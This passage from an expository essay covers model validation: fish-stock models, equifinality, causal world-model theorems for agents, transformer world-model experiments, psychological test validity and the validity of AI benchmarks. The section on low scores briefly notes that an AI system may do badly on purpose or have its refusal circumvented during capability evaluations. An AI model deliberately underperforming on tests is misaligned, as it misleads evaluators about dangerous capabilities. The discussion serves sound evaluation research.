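| 900 | 18 | 20 |
| 700 | 42 | 60 |
| 500 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 18 | 180 |

If boats start taking 60 fish a year, the stock in A collapses, because its growth never exceeds 50. In B the stock shrinks until its growth, 200 − 0.2N, equals 60, and it settles at 700. A manager who chose B because it was simpler would destroy the fishery if A was right, and could not have foreseen this from any record of the years before fishing.

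Even with fishing, the difference takes time to appear. Starting from 1,000 fish, A gives 786 after five years and B gives 798. After ten years the figures are 678 and 732, and after thirty they are 447 and 700. A runs out of fish in the 52nd year. A larger catch would reveal the difference sooner. If the boats took 500 fish at once, A would give 550 for the following year and B would give 600, and by the earlier standard four surveys would be enough to separate them. But if A is right, the stock would then need 11 years without fishing to get back above 900, which would be hard on people who live by fishing.

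A natural event can sometimes serve as the experiment. A disease that killed half the fish would also reduce the stock to a size at which the models' predictions differ. But the disease might also change how fast the survivors breed, and a modeller who didn't choose the disturbance can't easily rule that out. A deliberate catch changes the number of fish and may change little else.

Any disturbance tests the models only over the range of stock sizes that it produces. A third model could match A down to 500 fish but predict that the stock collapses below 300 because the few survivors struggle to find mates.

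### When many models fit

Oreskes and colleagues called this problem nonuniqueness. The British hydrologist Keith Beven calls it equifinality, and has argued since the early 1990s that it is normal for models in his field. A model that turns rainfall into river flow may have a dozen or more parameters. When modellers try thousands of combinations of values, they often find good fits scattered over most of the range they tried instead of clustered around one best set.

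In *The Future of Distributed Models* (1992), Beven and Andrew Binley proposed a way to make forecasts despite this. The modeller runs the model with many randomly chosen sets of parameters, discards those that fit the record badly, and makes forecasts with all the rest. For the fish stock, this would mean keeping both A and B, and telling the manager that a catch of 60 might leave 700 fish or none. That is more useful than a confident forecast from whichever model fit the record slightly better.

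Statisticians have objected that the spread of forecasts isn't a proper probability, because the modeller chooses the cutoff between good and bad fits. The spread also covers only the models that somebody thought of. A team that varied the growth rate and the limit in A ten thousand times would get a wide range of forecasts, but it would never test whether the young fish come from elsewhere.

Economists met a harder version of the problem. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the practice of estimating relationships from past data and then using them to simulate new policies. Those relationships come from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do, so a change in policy can change the relationships too. Suppose a government has occasionally surprised firms with a tax credit for new machinery, and investment rose each time. If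 it now promises the credit in every recession, firms that see a recession coming may put off buying machines until the credit arrives. A model fitted to the old data would not predict this delay. The Phillips curve failed for much the same reason.

In the fish example, the true rule stays the same, but the data cover too little of it. More data from smaller stocks would solve the problem. Lucas's problem would remain even if economists had data on every possible level of investment, because the rule depends on the policy. Fisheries can have both problems. If an agency begins to set quotas from the catches that crews report, the crews have a new reason to misreport them.

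Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This is sensible, but economists then have to know which things policy doesn't change, and past data may not settle that, just as the surveys didn't settle the choice between A and B.

### Testing the structure itself

People who build models of organisations have long tried to test structure separately from output. Jay Forrester and Peter Senge listed such tests in 1980, and Yaman Barlas later put them in order. As Pala and colleagues describe the scheme, in a direct structure test modellers compare one relationship at a time with what people know about the real system, without running the model. In a structure-oriented behaviour test, they run the model and look for behaviour that would reveal a fault in its structure. They compare the output with historical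 records only after they believe that the structure is adequate. In operations research, by contrast, most writers treat the comparison with data as the ultimate test.

Biologists could test the two fish models directly by finding out whether the young fish hatched locally. They could look for eggs and spawning adults, or compare the genes of young and old fish. They could do this even with the stock at 1,000, where the survey counts are useless for choosing between the models.

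One behaviour test is to give a model an extreme value and check whether the result makes sense. With no fish, A adds none and B adds 200. B's result is absurd for an isolated lake but right for a reef that receives larvae from other reefs. If the stock starts at 7,000, A removes 8,400 fish in a year, which is more than there are, while B passes the test. B's failure at zero matters a great deal to a manager worried about collapse, but A's failure at 7,000 probably doesn't matter to anybody, since the stock never gets that high.

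These tests are only as good as the knowledge behind them, as the budworm researchers learned. Pala and colleagues also point out that developers who judge their own model rely on the same beliefs they used to build it, so their judgement isn't independent.

Ecologists have developed a method that relies less on opinion. In *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (2005), Volker Grimm and colleagues recommend testing a model against several patterns at once, preferably of different kinds and at different scales. Reproducing any one pattern may be weak evidence, since many models could do it, but far fewer models can reproduce all of them together.

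In *Analysis of Habitat Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model* (2002), Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey studied how stream trout decide where to feed. They built a model in which each fish chooses its own place, and compared three rules for making that choice. A fish could go where it would grow fastest, where it was most likely to survive for the moment, or where it had the best prospects of surviving and growing to breeding size over the coming weeks. They tested each rule against six patterns that biologists had seen in real trout, such as moving to the banks during floods and taking more risks when food is scarce. Only the third rule reproduced all six.

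Suppose a wrong rule has an even chance of reproducing any one pattern. If the patterns are independent, its chance of reproducing all six is 1 in 64. They are rarely independent, because a rule that makes fish cautious will affect several of them, so the true chance is higher. Matching all six by luck is still much less likely than matching a single count of fish. The test can't rule out a fourth rule that nobody tried, and Beven's method has the same limitation.

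### What a capable agent must have learned

A mathematical argument also links good output to the right structure, for agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) that succeed under many interventions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, measure success by regret, which is how far an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible score. They prove that an agent whose regret stays small under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

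The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. In a much simplified case, a program forecasts each year whether a fish stock will be healthy or poor, and scores one point if it is right. Warming the water would make the stock poor with probability p. A researcher tells the program that somebody will either warm the water, with probability q, or restock it, which guarantees a healthy stock. The chance of a poor stock is then q times p, so a perfect forecaster switches from "healthy" to "poor" when this product passes one half. If the researcher raises q slowly and the program switches at 0.625, the researcher can infer from the forecasts alone that p is 0.8.

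If the program is allowed a regret of 0.05, it may switch a little early or late, so a switch at 0.625 shows only that p lies between 0.76 and 0.84. Similarly, in the general theorem, every cause-effect relation and probability among the variables that influence the agent's score can be inferred from its choices if it has no regret. With a small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may go undetected.

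The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. A forecast meets this condition, but a fishing quota doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so that at least some changes call for a different choice.
- The variables have a finite number of possible values and include all common causes.
- The agent does well under all "local" interventions on these variables and under random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, for example by fixing its value.

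The result also holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes those where the numbers balance so exactly that a cause never affects the expected score. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could cope at least as well if told.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed the first assumption. Its version covers agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory or a program that sets quotas.

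Another result concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that sees the full state of its environment and follows instructions consisting of up to n steps. The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its choices determine the probability P of any transition from one state to another with an error of at most

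√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The agent chooses between two goals, making an action succeed at most k times in the next n attempts or making it succeed more than k times. A good agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If n is 100 and the agent's preference changes when k is around 30, the action must succeed about 30% of the time.

For a transition with an even chance, 101 steps and δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. With the same settings, the maximum error for a transition with a probability of 1 in 100 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat a rare event as impossible and still meet the conditions, which is a serious gap if that event is the collapse of a fishery. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only immediate results, because its choices then put no useful limit on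 the probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer instructions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided δ is less than one half. Cifuentes points out that, oddly, an agent in this setting can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world at all. Real managers are often in that position. For example, a program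 that has to keep next year's survey count above 800 has a goal about the survey rather than the fish.

### Few shifts and many shifts

None of these theorems applies to an agent that has succeeded under only a few changes. Richens and Everitt expect, but don't prove, that such an agent has some causal knowledge, though less than one that has succeeded under many. It might have very little, since a forecaster tested only on fish stocks between 900 and 1,000 could rely on either model A or model B.

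Showing that an agent meets the conditions of the 2024 theorem would require testing it under interventions on every relevant variable, and anyone able to do that could usually study the causes directly. The theorem is more useful for what it implies about an agent whose causal model is badly wrong. Such an agent must do badly under some intervention, even if it has passed every test so far.

"Learned" also has a narrow meaning here. The theorems show only that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the agent contains anything like a map or an equation, or consults one before it acts. They add that following new instructions takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. An agent can follow new instructions perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

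### Taxi routes without a street map

Experiments show how well a system can predict without being required to cope with many changes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on taxi directions in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, but the networks saw only the directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third from 91 million random walks through the city.

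All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But predicting a legal turn can be easy. The researchers illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It succeeds for the same reason a flat line matched the seabird counts.

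They therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and the taxi has the same destination, the same onward routes are possible, so a network with a coherent map should treat the two cases alike. The random-walk network passed this test about half the time, and the others 10% and 5% of the time. The map that best fitted the random-walk network's directions included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

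The researchers exposed the difference by sometimes replacing each network's chosen turn with another legal one, a detour, and letting it continue. With detours at 1% of turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed a valid trip 69% of the time, down from 99% without them. With detours at 10% of turns, it completed 8% of trips. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of trips when half of its turns were detours, and 74% when three quarters were.

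Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, just as surveys of a stock that stays near 1,000 rarely show how it behaves at other levels. Random walks cover much more of the city. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games handled forced moves and one trained on championship games did not.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a later study, disputes what the bad map means. The researchers looked inside the random-walk network and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan. By altering the network's internal state, they also showed that it uses this map to navigate. They think the fault lies in the processes that locate the taxi on the map and guide it. If so, neither good nor bad output proves whether a network has the right structure. However, the network they examined was the one that had done best,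 so the finding doesn't show that the two trained on shorter routes also had a good map.

The training method matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network trained on random walks to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state. The map of Manhattan reconstructed from this network was visibly closer to the real one.

### Orbits without gravity

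In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Kepler could predict orbits from the rule that they are ellipses, but Newton explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law or only a way to predict orbits.

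They trained it a little further to predict forces, reasoning that a network which already relied on Newton's laws would learn this from few examples. Its force predictions for our own solar system were poor. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Across five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsense. One contained a single mass and no distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

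The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network had to infer the masses from positions, while the comparison model was given them. The force depends on the masses of both the planet and its star, and a light planet's orbit reveals the star's mass but hardly anything about the planet's own. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a network that had learned how gravity works should at least have made the force weaker at larger distances and got its direction right, which doesn't require knowing the masses.

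Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu's team used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, and then varied how many past positions the network could see.

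When the network was given 100 past positions, researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from its internal state almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it was given only two, the reverse was true. The first network was thus more like Kepler and the second more like Newton. The Keplerian network made better predictions, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less well.

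Both descriptions are true of an undisturbed planet. If something knocked the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would no longer describe its path, but the force would still depend only on where the planet is. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian kind of network would do better in such unfamiliar situations. Their task was easier than Vafa's, because all their planets orbited a star of the same mass.

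Building in some physics can improve forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along a real orbit, as well as its position. Adding angular momentum cut the average squared error of the position forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14, in units based on the earth-sun distance, and the error fell in all five pairs of training runs. But when compared with a network trained on an extra quantity that isn't constant, the network did better in only three of five cases, so some of the gain may come from training on any extra quantity.

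Better forecasts didn't always mean better physics, either. When Christou and colleagues gave another network information about the distances and relative motion between bodies, its average forecast error fell by more than two thirds, from 0.20 to 0.06. But the angular momentum of the planets in its forecasts, which should have stayed constant, drifted about a third more than before.

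## What it means for a test to be valid

A student can pass a test of reasoning by remembering the answers, much as a neural network can forecast orbits without learning how gravity works. Psychologists have argued for about a century over what makes a test valid, and their dispute resembles the one among modellers. At first, many judged a test by its correlation with an outside criterion, such as college grades. (A correlation of 0 means two sets of figures have no straight-line relation, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.) J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Like Friedman's view of economic theory, as it is usually read, this gives little reason to ask what produces the numbers.

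### Constructs

Comparing a test with a criterion doesn't validate the test if nobody knows how good the criterion is. Psychiatrists' ratings of anxiety, for example, may be no better than the anxiety test they are used to check. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate tests that have no trusted criterion. They used the word "construct" for the attribute that the scores are supposed to reflect. Psychologists suppose that people have this attribute to some degree, and that those who have it will probably act in certain ways in certain situations.

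In their main example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating, but a psychologist who thinks X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as academic ambition. Further studies show that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. One would expect a measure of ambition to correlate with social class and career aims, but X hardly does, so anxiety explains the whole pattern better than ambition does.

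Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observable things. This network allows a test to become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. People originally believed thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, but now they trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Similarly, psychologists kept Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with teachers' judgements, but by 1955 they would trust a high score over the complaints of three teachers.

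A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If two tests of the same construct don't correlate, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, just as the astronomers who saw no shift in the stars couldn't tell which of their assumptions was wrong. Experiments can help. Suppose coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test. If their schoolwork improves too, the rise counts in the test's favour, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. When an AI developer trains a system on questions like those in a benchmark, one could likewise ask whether the system's work outside the benchmark improves or only its score.

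In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske gave this kind of checking a standard form. They recommended measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods. Doing so can provide both convergent evidence that different methods of measuring the same construct agree and discriminant evidence that measures of different constructs don't agree too closely.

Suppose psychologists measure anxiety and ambition in the same students, using a questionnaire and friends' ratings for each. The two measures of anxiety correlate 0.45, which is some convergent evidence. But the anxiety questionnaire correlates 0.70 with the ambition questionnaire, while the friends' ratings of anxiety and ambition correlate only 0.10. Both questionnaires probably also measure something else, such as the students' habit of agreeing with any statement they read.

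Evaluators of AI could use the same design. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to separate a language model's common-sense reasoning from its knowledge. An evaluator could test each one with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If the two multiple-choice tests agreed more closely than the two reasoning tests, the scores would depend heavily on the format.

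Psychologists have praised this programme more than they have followed it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few researchers use such networks to quantify construct validity, and concludes that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Scores that mean something and tests that measure something

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane of the Educational Testing Service held that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores and the ways they use them, rather than of the test itself. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) gives the example of a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. Poor readers get scores that are "invalidly low" as measures of what they know. But the same questions may be fair if a college wants to predict who will pass a course that requires both knowledge and reading.

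He called this fault construct-irrelevant difficulty. Its opposite is construct-irrelevant easiness, as when the wording of a question gives away the answer. A test can also leave out part of the construct. Bean and colleagues describe how this could happen to an AI benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a system can handle awkward numbers.

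Kane turned this view into a procedure. The tester writes out every inference that leads from the answers to a conclusion or a decision, along with its assumptions, and then judges how plausible they are. More ambitious claims need more support, and showing that scores mean what people think they mean doesn't justify every use of them. American professional standards follow this approach, defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). This is close to Parker's view that whether a model is adequate depends on the purpose and context.

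In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. For example, a mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because differences in temperature move the mercury.

An earlier version of the argument, in Borsboom's thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, shows why correlation isn't enough to make a test valid. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a sound meter doesn't measure light. A measurement can also be perfect without correlating with anything. If someone correctly measures rods that are all the same length, the readings don't vary, so there can be no correlation.

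Borsboom also criticizes defining an attribute by its place in a nomological network. If intelligence is whatever is associated with more general knowledge and less crime, many attributes besides intelligence fit the description. Newman raised a similar objection to Russell, that a pattern of relations doesn't determine which things are related.

Borsboom argues against Messick and Kane with a "number test", which asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence for this interpretation is excellent, so the interpretation is valid on their view, even though the test is worthless. They could reply that they meant only interpretations on which a test measures something. But Borsboom argues that such an interpretation is right only if the test does measure that thing, which is what he already meant by validity.

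A related difficulty seems more serious. If validity is the degree of support, a test of an attribute that doesn't exist could be valid while the evidence was misleading and become invalid when somebody found the mistake, even though the test itself hadn't changed. Messick accepts something like this when he calls validity "an evolving property", but most people would say that the test had never been valid.

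The best objection to Borsboom's definition is that it counts too many tests as valid. Knowledge of history affects scores on a history test written in difficult prose, so by his definition the test is valid for measuring that knowledge, even if poor readers' scores greatly understate what they know. Borsboom accepts this, and thinks bias and unreliability affect how well a test measures but have no direct bearing on whether it is valid. But a school that uses the scores needs to know how well the test measures, and being told that the test is "valid" could easily mislead it.

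His definition also gives no method for finding out whether an attribute exists, and he admits that such claims are hard to prove or refute. Borsboom and colleagues recommend studying how an attribute affects people's answers, though, much as some modellers test a model's structure directly. Kane's approach also has practical problems. A presentation hosted by NAGB, the board that sets policy for the main national school tests in the US, quotes his remark that validity theory has been more successful at producing general frameworks than clear guidance.

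The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Borsboom states what has to be true and Kane describes how to argue for it. They disagree about scores that are useful but don't measure any one thing. Borsboom's example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. He calls it an index, something people construct rather than measure. An average of an AI system's scores in coding, law and chemistry may also be an index, and could be a useful summary even if no single ability explains the scores.

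### Where the comparison with simulation breaks down

Different abilities can produce the same test score, just as different model structures can produce the same output. Borsboom's position is close to that of modellers who want a model's structure to be realistic.

A simulation is supposed to behave like its target, but a measuring instrument only has to respond to what it measures. A thermometer, for example, doesn't have to behave like the weather. An evaluation is a kind of instrument: it produces no scores until the AI system answers, whereas a fish model can run with no contact with the sea. So it makes no sense to ask whether the structure of a benchmark matches the inside of a neural network.

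However, an evaluation does contain two models of other things. Its tasks model some real use, and as with any model, we can ask what they leave out. Its scoring rule models the structure of an ability. For instance, averaging scores treats the ability as a single quantity, so success on one task makes up for failure on another.

The rule for scoring repeated attempts matters just as much. Suppose a system has an even chance of solving each task on each attempt. If evaluators give it five attempts and count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, it will score about 97%. If they require all five to succeed, it will score about 3%. The first rule suits a programmer who can check each answer and discard the bad ones, and the second suits a firm that will run the system unsupervised.

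### Which assumptions license which conclusion

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies Kane's method to AI benchmarks. It uses the formula M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M support an inference I only together with further assumptions A. It describes five kinds of inference and gives assumptions that are enough to justify each.

| Inference | What people conclude | What they have to assume |
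|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The system would do as well on new items from the same source | The items are independent of the system, sampled at random and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on related benchmarks | Results hold up on related tasks and data, and tell us about results under other scoring rules |
| Conceptualization | It would do as well at the task in general | The items capture the task, the data cover its categories and the scoring reflects success |
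| Predictability | No system could do better | The systems are varied enough, the data are plentiful and include the relevant information |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule serves its goal, treats groups fairly and does no wider harm |

Freiesleben and Zezulka first consider ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers cut the error rate from 28.2% to 3.57%. Another team later rebuilt the test with new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as it could. The systems did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same, and other image benchmarks gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence of which systems are better at classifying images, but poor evidence of how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

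ImageNet's scoring was also odd. A system made five guesses and got full credit if one of them matched the official label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" counted as a success. A system that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign got no credit, even if the dog was sitting in a street.

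In the other case, all the scores are low. In 2017, sociologists invited researchers to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds would turn out, using survey data on 4,242 families. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best of 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These scores show that nobody could predict well from those data, which is a much narrower claim than that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The survey recorded 12,942 facts about each family, a great many for so few families, and still missed important ones. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found a girl who had done better at school than predicted, apparently because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family.

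People don't always need to go through the whole list. A firm that only wants to know how well a system will do the firm's own work can test the system on that work, without deciding what it can conclude from the benchmark about the task in general.

### What "capability" can mean

The word "capability" causes trouble because people use it in at least three senses. In one sense, it means only success on the tasks in the test. A claim about capability in this sense is safe but doesn't extend to any other task. This sense also makes every test perfectly valid. Borsboom points out that if we define an ability as whatever a test's scores show on average, each test measures its own ability without fail.

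More often, people mean a disposition to succeed under suitable conditions. Sugar in a dry jar is soluble even though it isn't dissolving, and a system may be able to repair a program even though nobody has asked it to. The conditions have to be part of the claim, because a system might succeed with a web browser, ten attempts and clear instructions but fail without them.

Or people may mean an inner mechanism that produces the success. A system can multiply two numbers by following a procedure or by recalling a table, so two systems with the same disposition may have different mechanisms. A mechanism can also exist without producing consistently good results. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the directions given by the taxi network trained on random walks, and the map included streets that don't exist. But researchers who later looked inside that network reported finding a faithful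 map of Manhattan.

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warn psychologists that although differences in intelligence may cause differences in people's scores, it doesn't follow that something called intelligence produces the answers inside any one person. Similarly, a single factor might explain why some AI systems outscore others on most tests, even if no part of any system corresponds to it.

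Most AI research reports success on tasks. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* surveyed more than 125 papers and placed 72 in the benchmarking tradition, which mostly reports this kind of success, but only 15 in a tradition that tries to measure an underlying ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that a claim about an underlying ability needs more than the first three sets of assumptions in the table. It also needs a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to others, and test items that represent the behaviour the theory links to it. Tests designed for humans don't automatically provide these when they are used on machines. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also follow a client's story and notice when a date is wrong, but we can't assume that a machine that passes can do the same.

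### One score and three claims

Suppose a benchmark has 400 programming tasks, of which 320 are repairs to existing programs and 80 are requests for new features. System A completes 248 tasks (62%) and system B completes 220 (55%). People might use A's score to rank the two systems, to forecast how well A will perform in a firm, or to argue that A lacks a dangerous skill.

To rank the systems on tasks of this kind, evaluators have to give both the same tools, time and number of attempts, and check that neither developer trained its system on the answers. They also have to rule out luck. Suppose both systems solved 200 of the tasks, A alone solved another 48 and B alone solved another 20. If the systems were equally good, each of those 68 tasks would be equally likely to have been solved by A or by B, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 1,000 times. Some faults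 do little harm to a ranking. For example, if both developers trained on the answers to the same extent, both scores would be too high, but the order might still be right. To claim that A is better at programming in general, evaluators would want to see it lead on other benchmarks too.

A firm considering buying A needs different evidence. A completed 70% of the repairs but only 30% of the new features, while B completed 55% of each. If 70% of the firm's jobs are new features, the rest are repairs, and both are as hard as those in the benchmark, A will complete 42% of the jobs and B will complete 55%. The firm should prefer B, although the ranking was correct for the benchmark's mix of tasks.

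Even 42% may be too high, because the firm's programmers might reject code that passes an automatic check but is hard to maintain. The firm would learn more by trying both systems on a random sample of its own jobs and having those programmers judge the results. With 100 jobs, it would know each success rate to within about 10 percentage points. It wouldn't need a theory of programming ability. As Cronbach and Meehl remarked, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test score predicts something that matters to the employer.

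Now suppose A's developer argues that A can't break into a well-defended computer network, because breaking in takes harder programming than the benchmark does and A failed 38% of the benchmark. This argument holds only if a break-in requires the skills that A lacked. It may not, because an attacker can use existing tools or combine many easy steps. Evaluators could avoid relying on this assumption by asking A to break into a practice network.

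They would still have to allow for repeated attempts. The firm cares about how often A succeeds, so an average suits it, but an attacker may need only one success. If A succeeded in 2% of attempts, its score would look negligible, yet an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of getting in at least once. Even 100 failures in a row wouldn't rule out a success rate of 3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing them.

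### What a low score shows

The firm wants to know how A will do when its own staff use it in their usual way, so it doesn't matter much whether somebody else could get better results. But the claim that A can't break into a network is true only if nobody could get A to do it. To support that claim, evaluators have to test A at its best, and they often can't be sure that they have.

A system can fail a test for many reasons besides lack of skill. The instructions may be unclear, or the evaluators may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. It may solve the problem but write the answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues found that roughly one in five benchmarks required a specific format. It may refuse because its developer trained it to decline dangerous requests, although someone else might get round the refusal. It may also do badly on purpose. Psychologists have long known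 that a low score can mislead even when the person taking the test is trying to do well. Cronbach and Meehl noted that if students often misread the questions in a mathematics test, a low score may not mean that they are bad at mathematics.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* warns that failing to find flaws doesn't show that a system is safe, and adds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The warning is right, but the slogan is a little too strong. A failed attempt to elicit a skill is evidence that the system lacks it, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to reveal the skill if the system had it.

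Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that A has the skill. A system with the skill would score zero on a thorough test 5% of the time and on a hasty test 60% of the time, while a system without it would always score zero on both. If A scores zero on the thorough test, the chance that it has the skill is 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. If it scores zero on the hasty test, the chance is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

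To show that a test is thorough, evaluators can vary the instructions, add tools, allow more attempts and give the system extra training on similar problems. If the system's score is still rising when they stop, they haven't found its limit. They can also run the test on a system known to have the skill, since a test that fails to detect the skill there would probably miss it in A too. Several independent teams should try, because one team may overlook a method that another would think of. Even then, a method that nobody tried might work, just as 160 poor models didn't show that nobody could predict the lives of those teenagers.

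A success is easier to interpret than a failure. If A breaks into the practice network even once without help, its developer can no longer say it lacks the skill, unless A found the password in a file the evaluators had left there by mistake.

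## What AI benchmark scores have been found to measure

Bean and colleagues studied how often people who publish a benchmark check what it measures before anybody relies on the scores. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about what its authors wanted to measure, where the tasks came from, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

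Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability or quality in question, but nearly half of these definitions were of something that people define in different ways, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, even counting papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared their benchmark with others for the same ability, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing systems. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so readers often can't tell from the scores alone whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

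These percentages are rough. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential.

A benchmark can be good even if its creators never showed that it was. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but were more critical of its use as a test of logical reasoning. They also noted that systems score markedly lower on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in the systems' training data.

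### Factor analysis

Other researchers have started from the scores and applied factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They take the correlations between tests and look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for them. In the simplest version, a score is the factor multiplied by a weight, called a loading, plus an error specific to that test. If algebra has a loading of 0.9 and geometry a loading of 0.8 on the same factor, and nothing else connects them, they should correlate 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A program searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations. If spelling and grammar also correlate 0.72 with each other but only 0.1 with algebra and geometry, one factor can't account for all the correlations, so the researcher adds a second.

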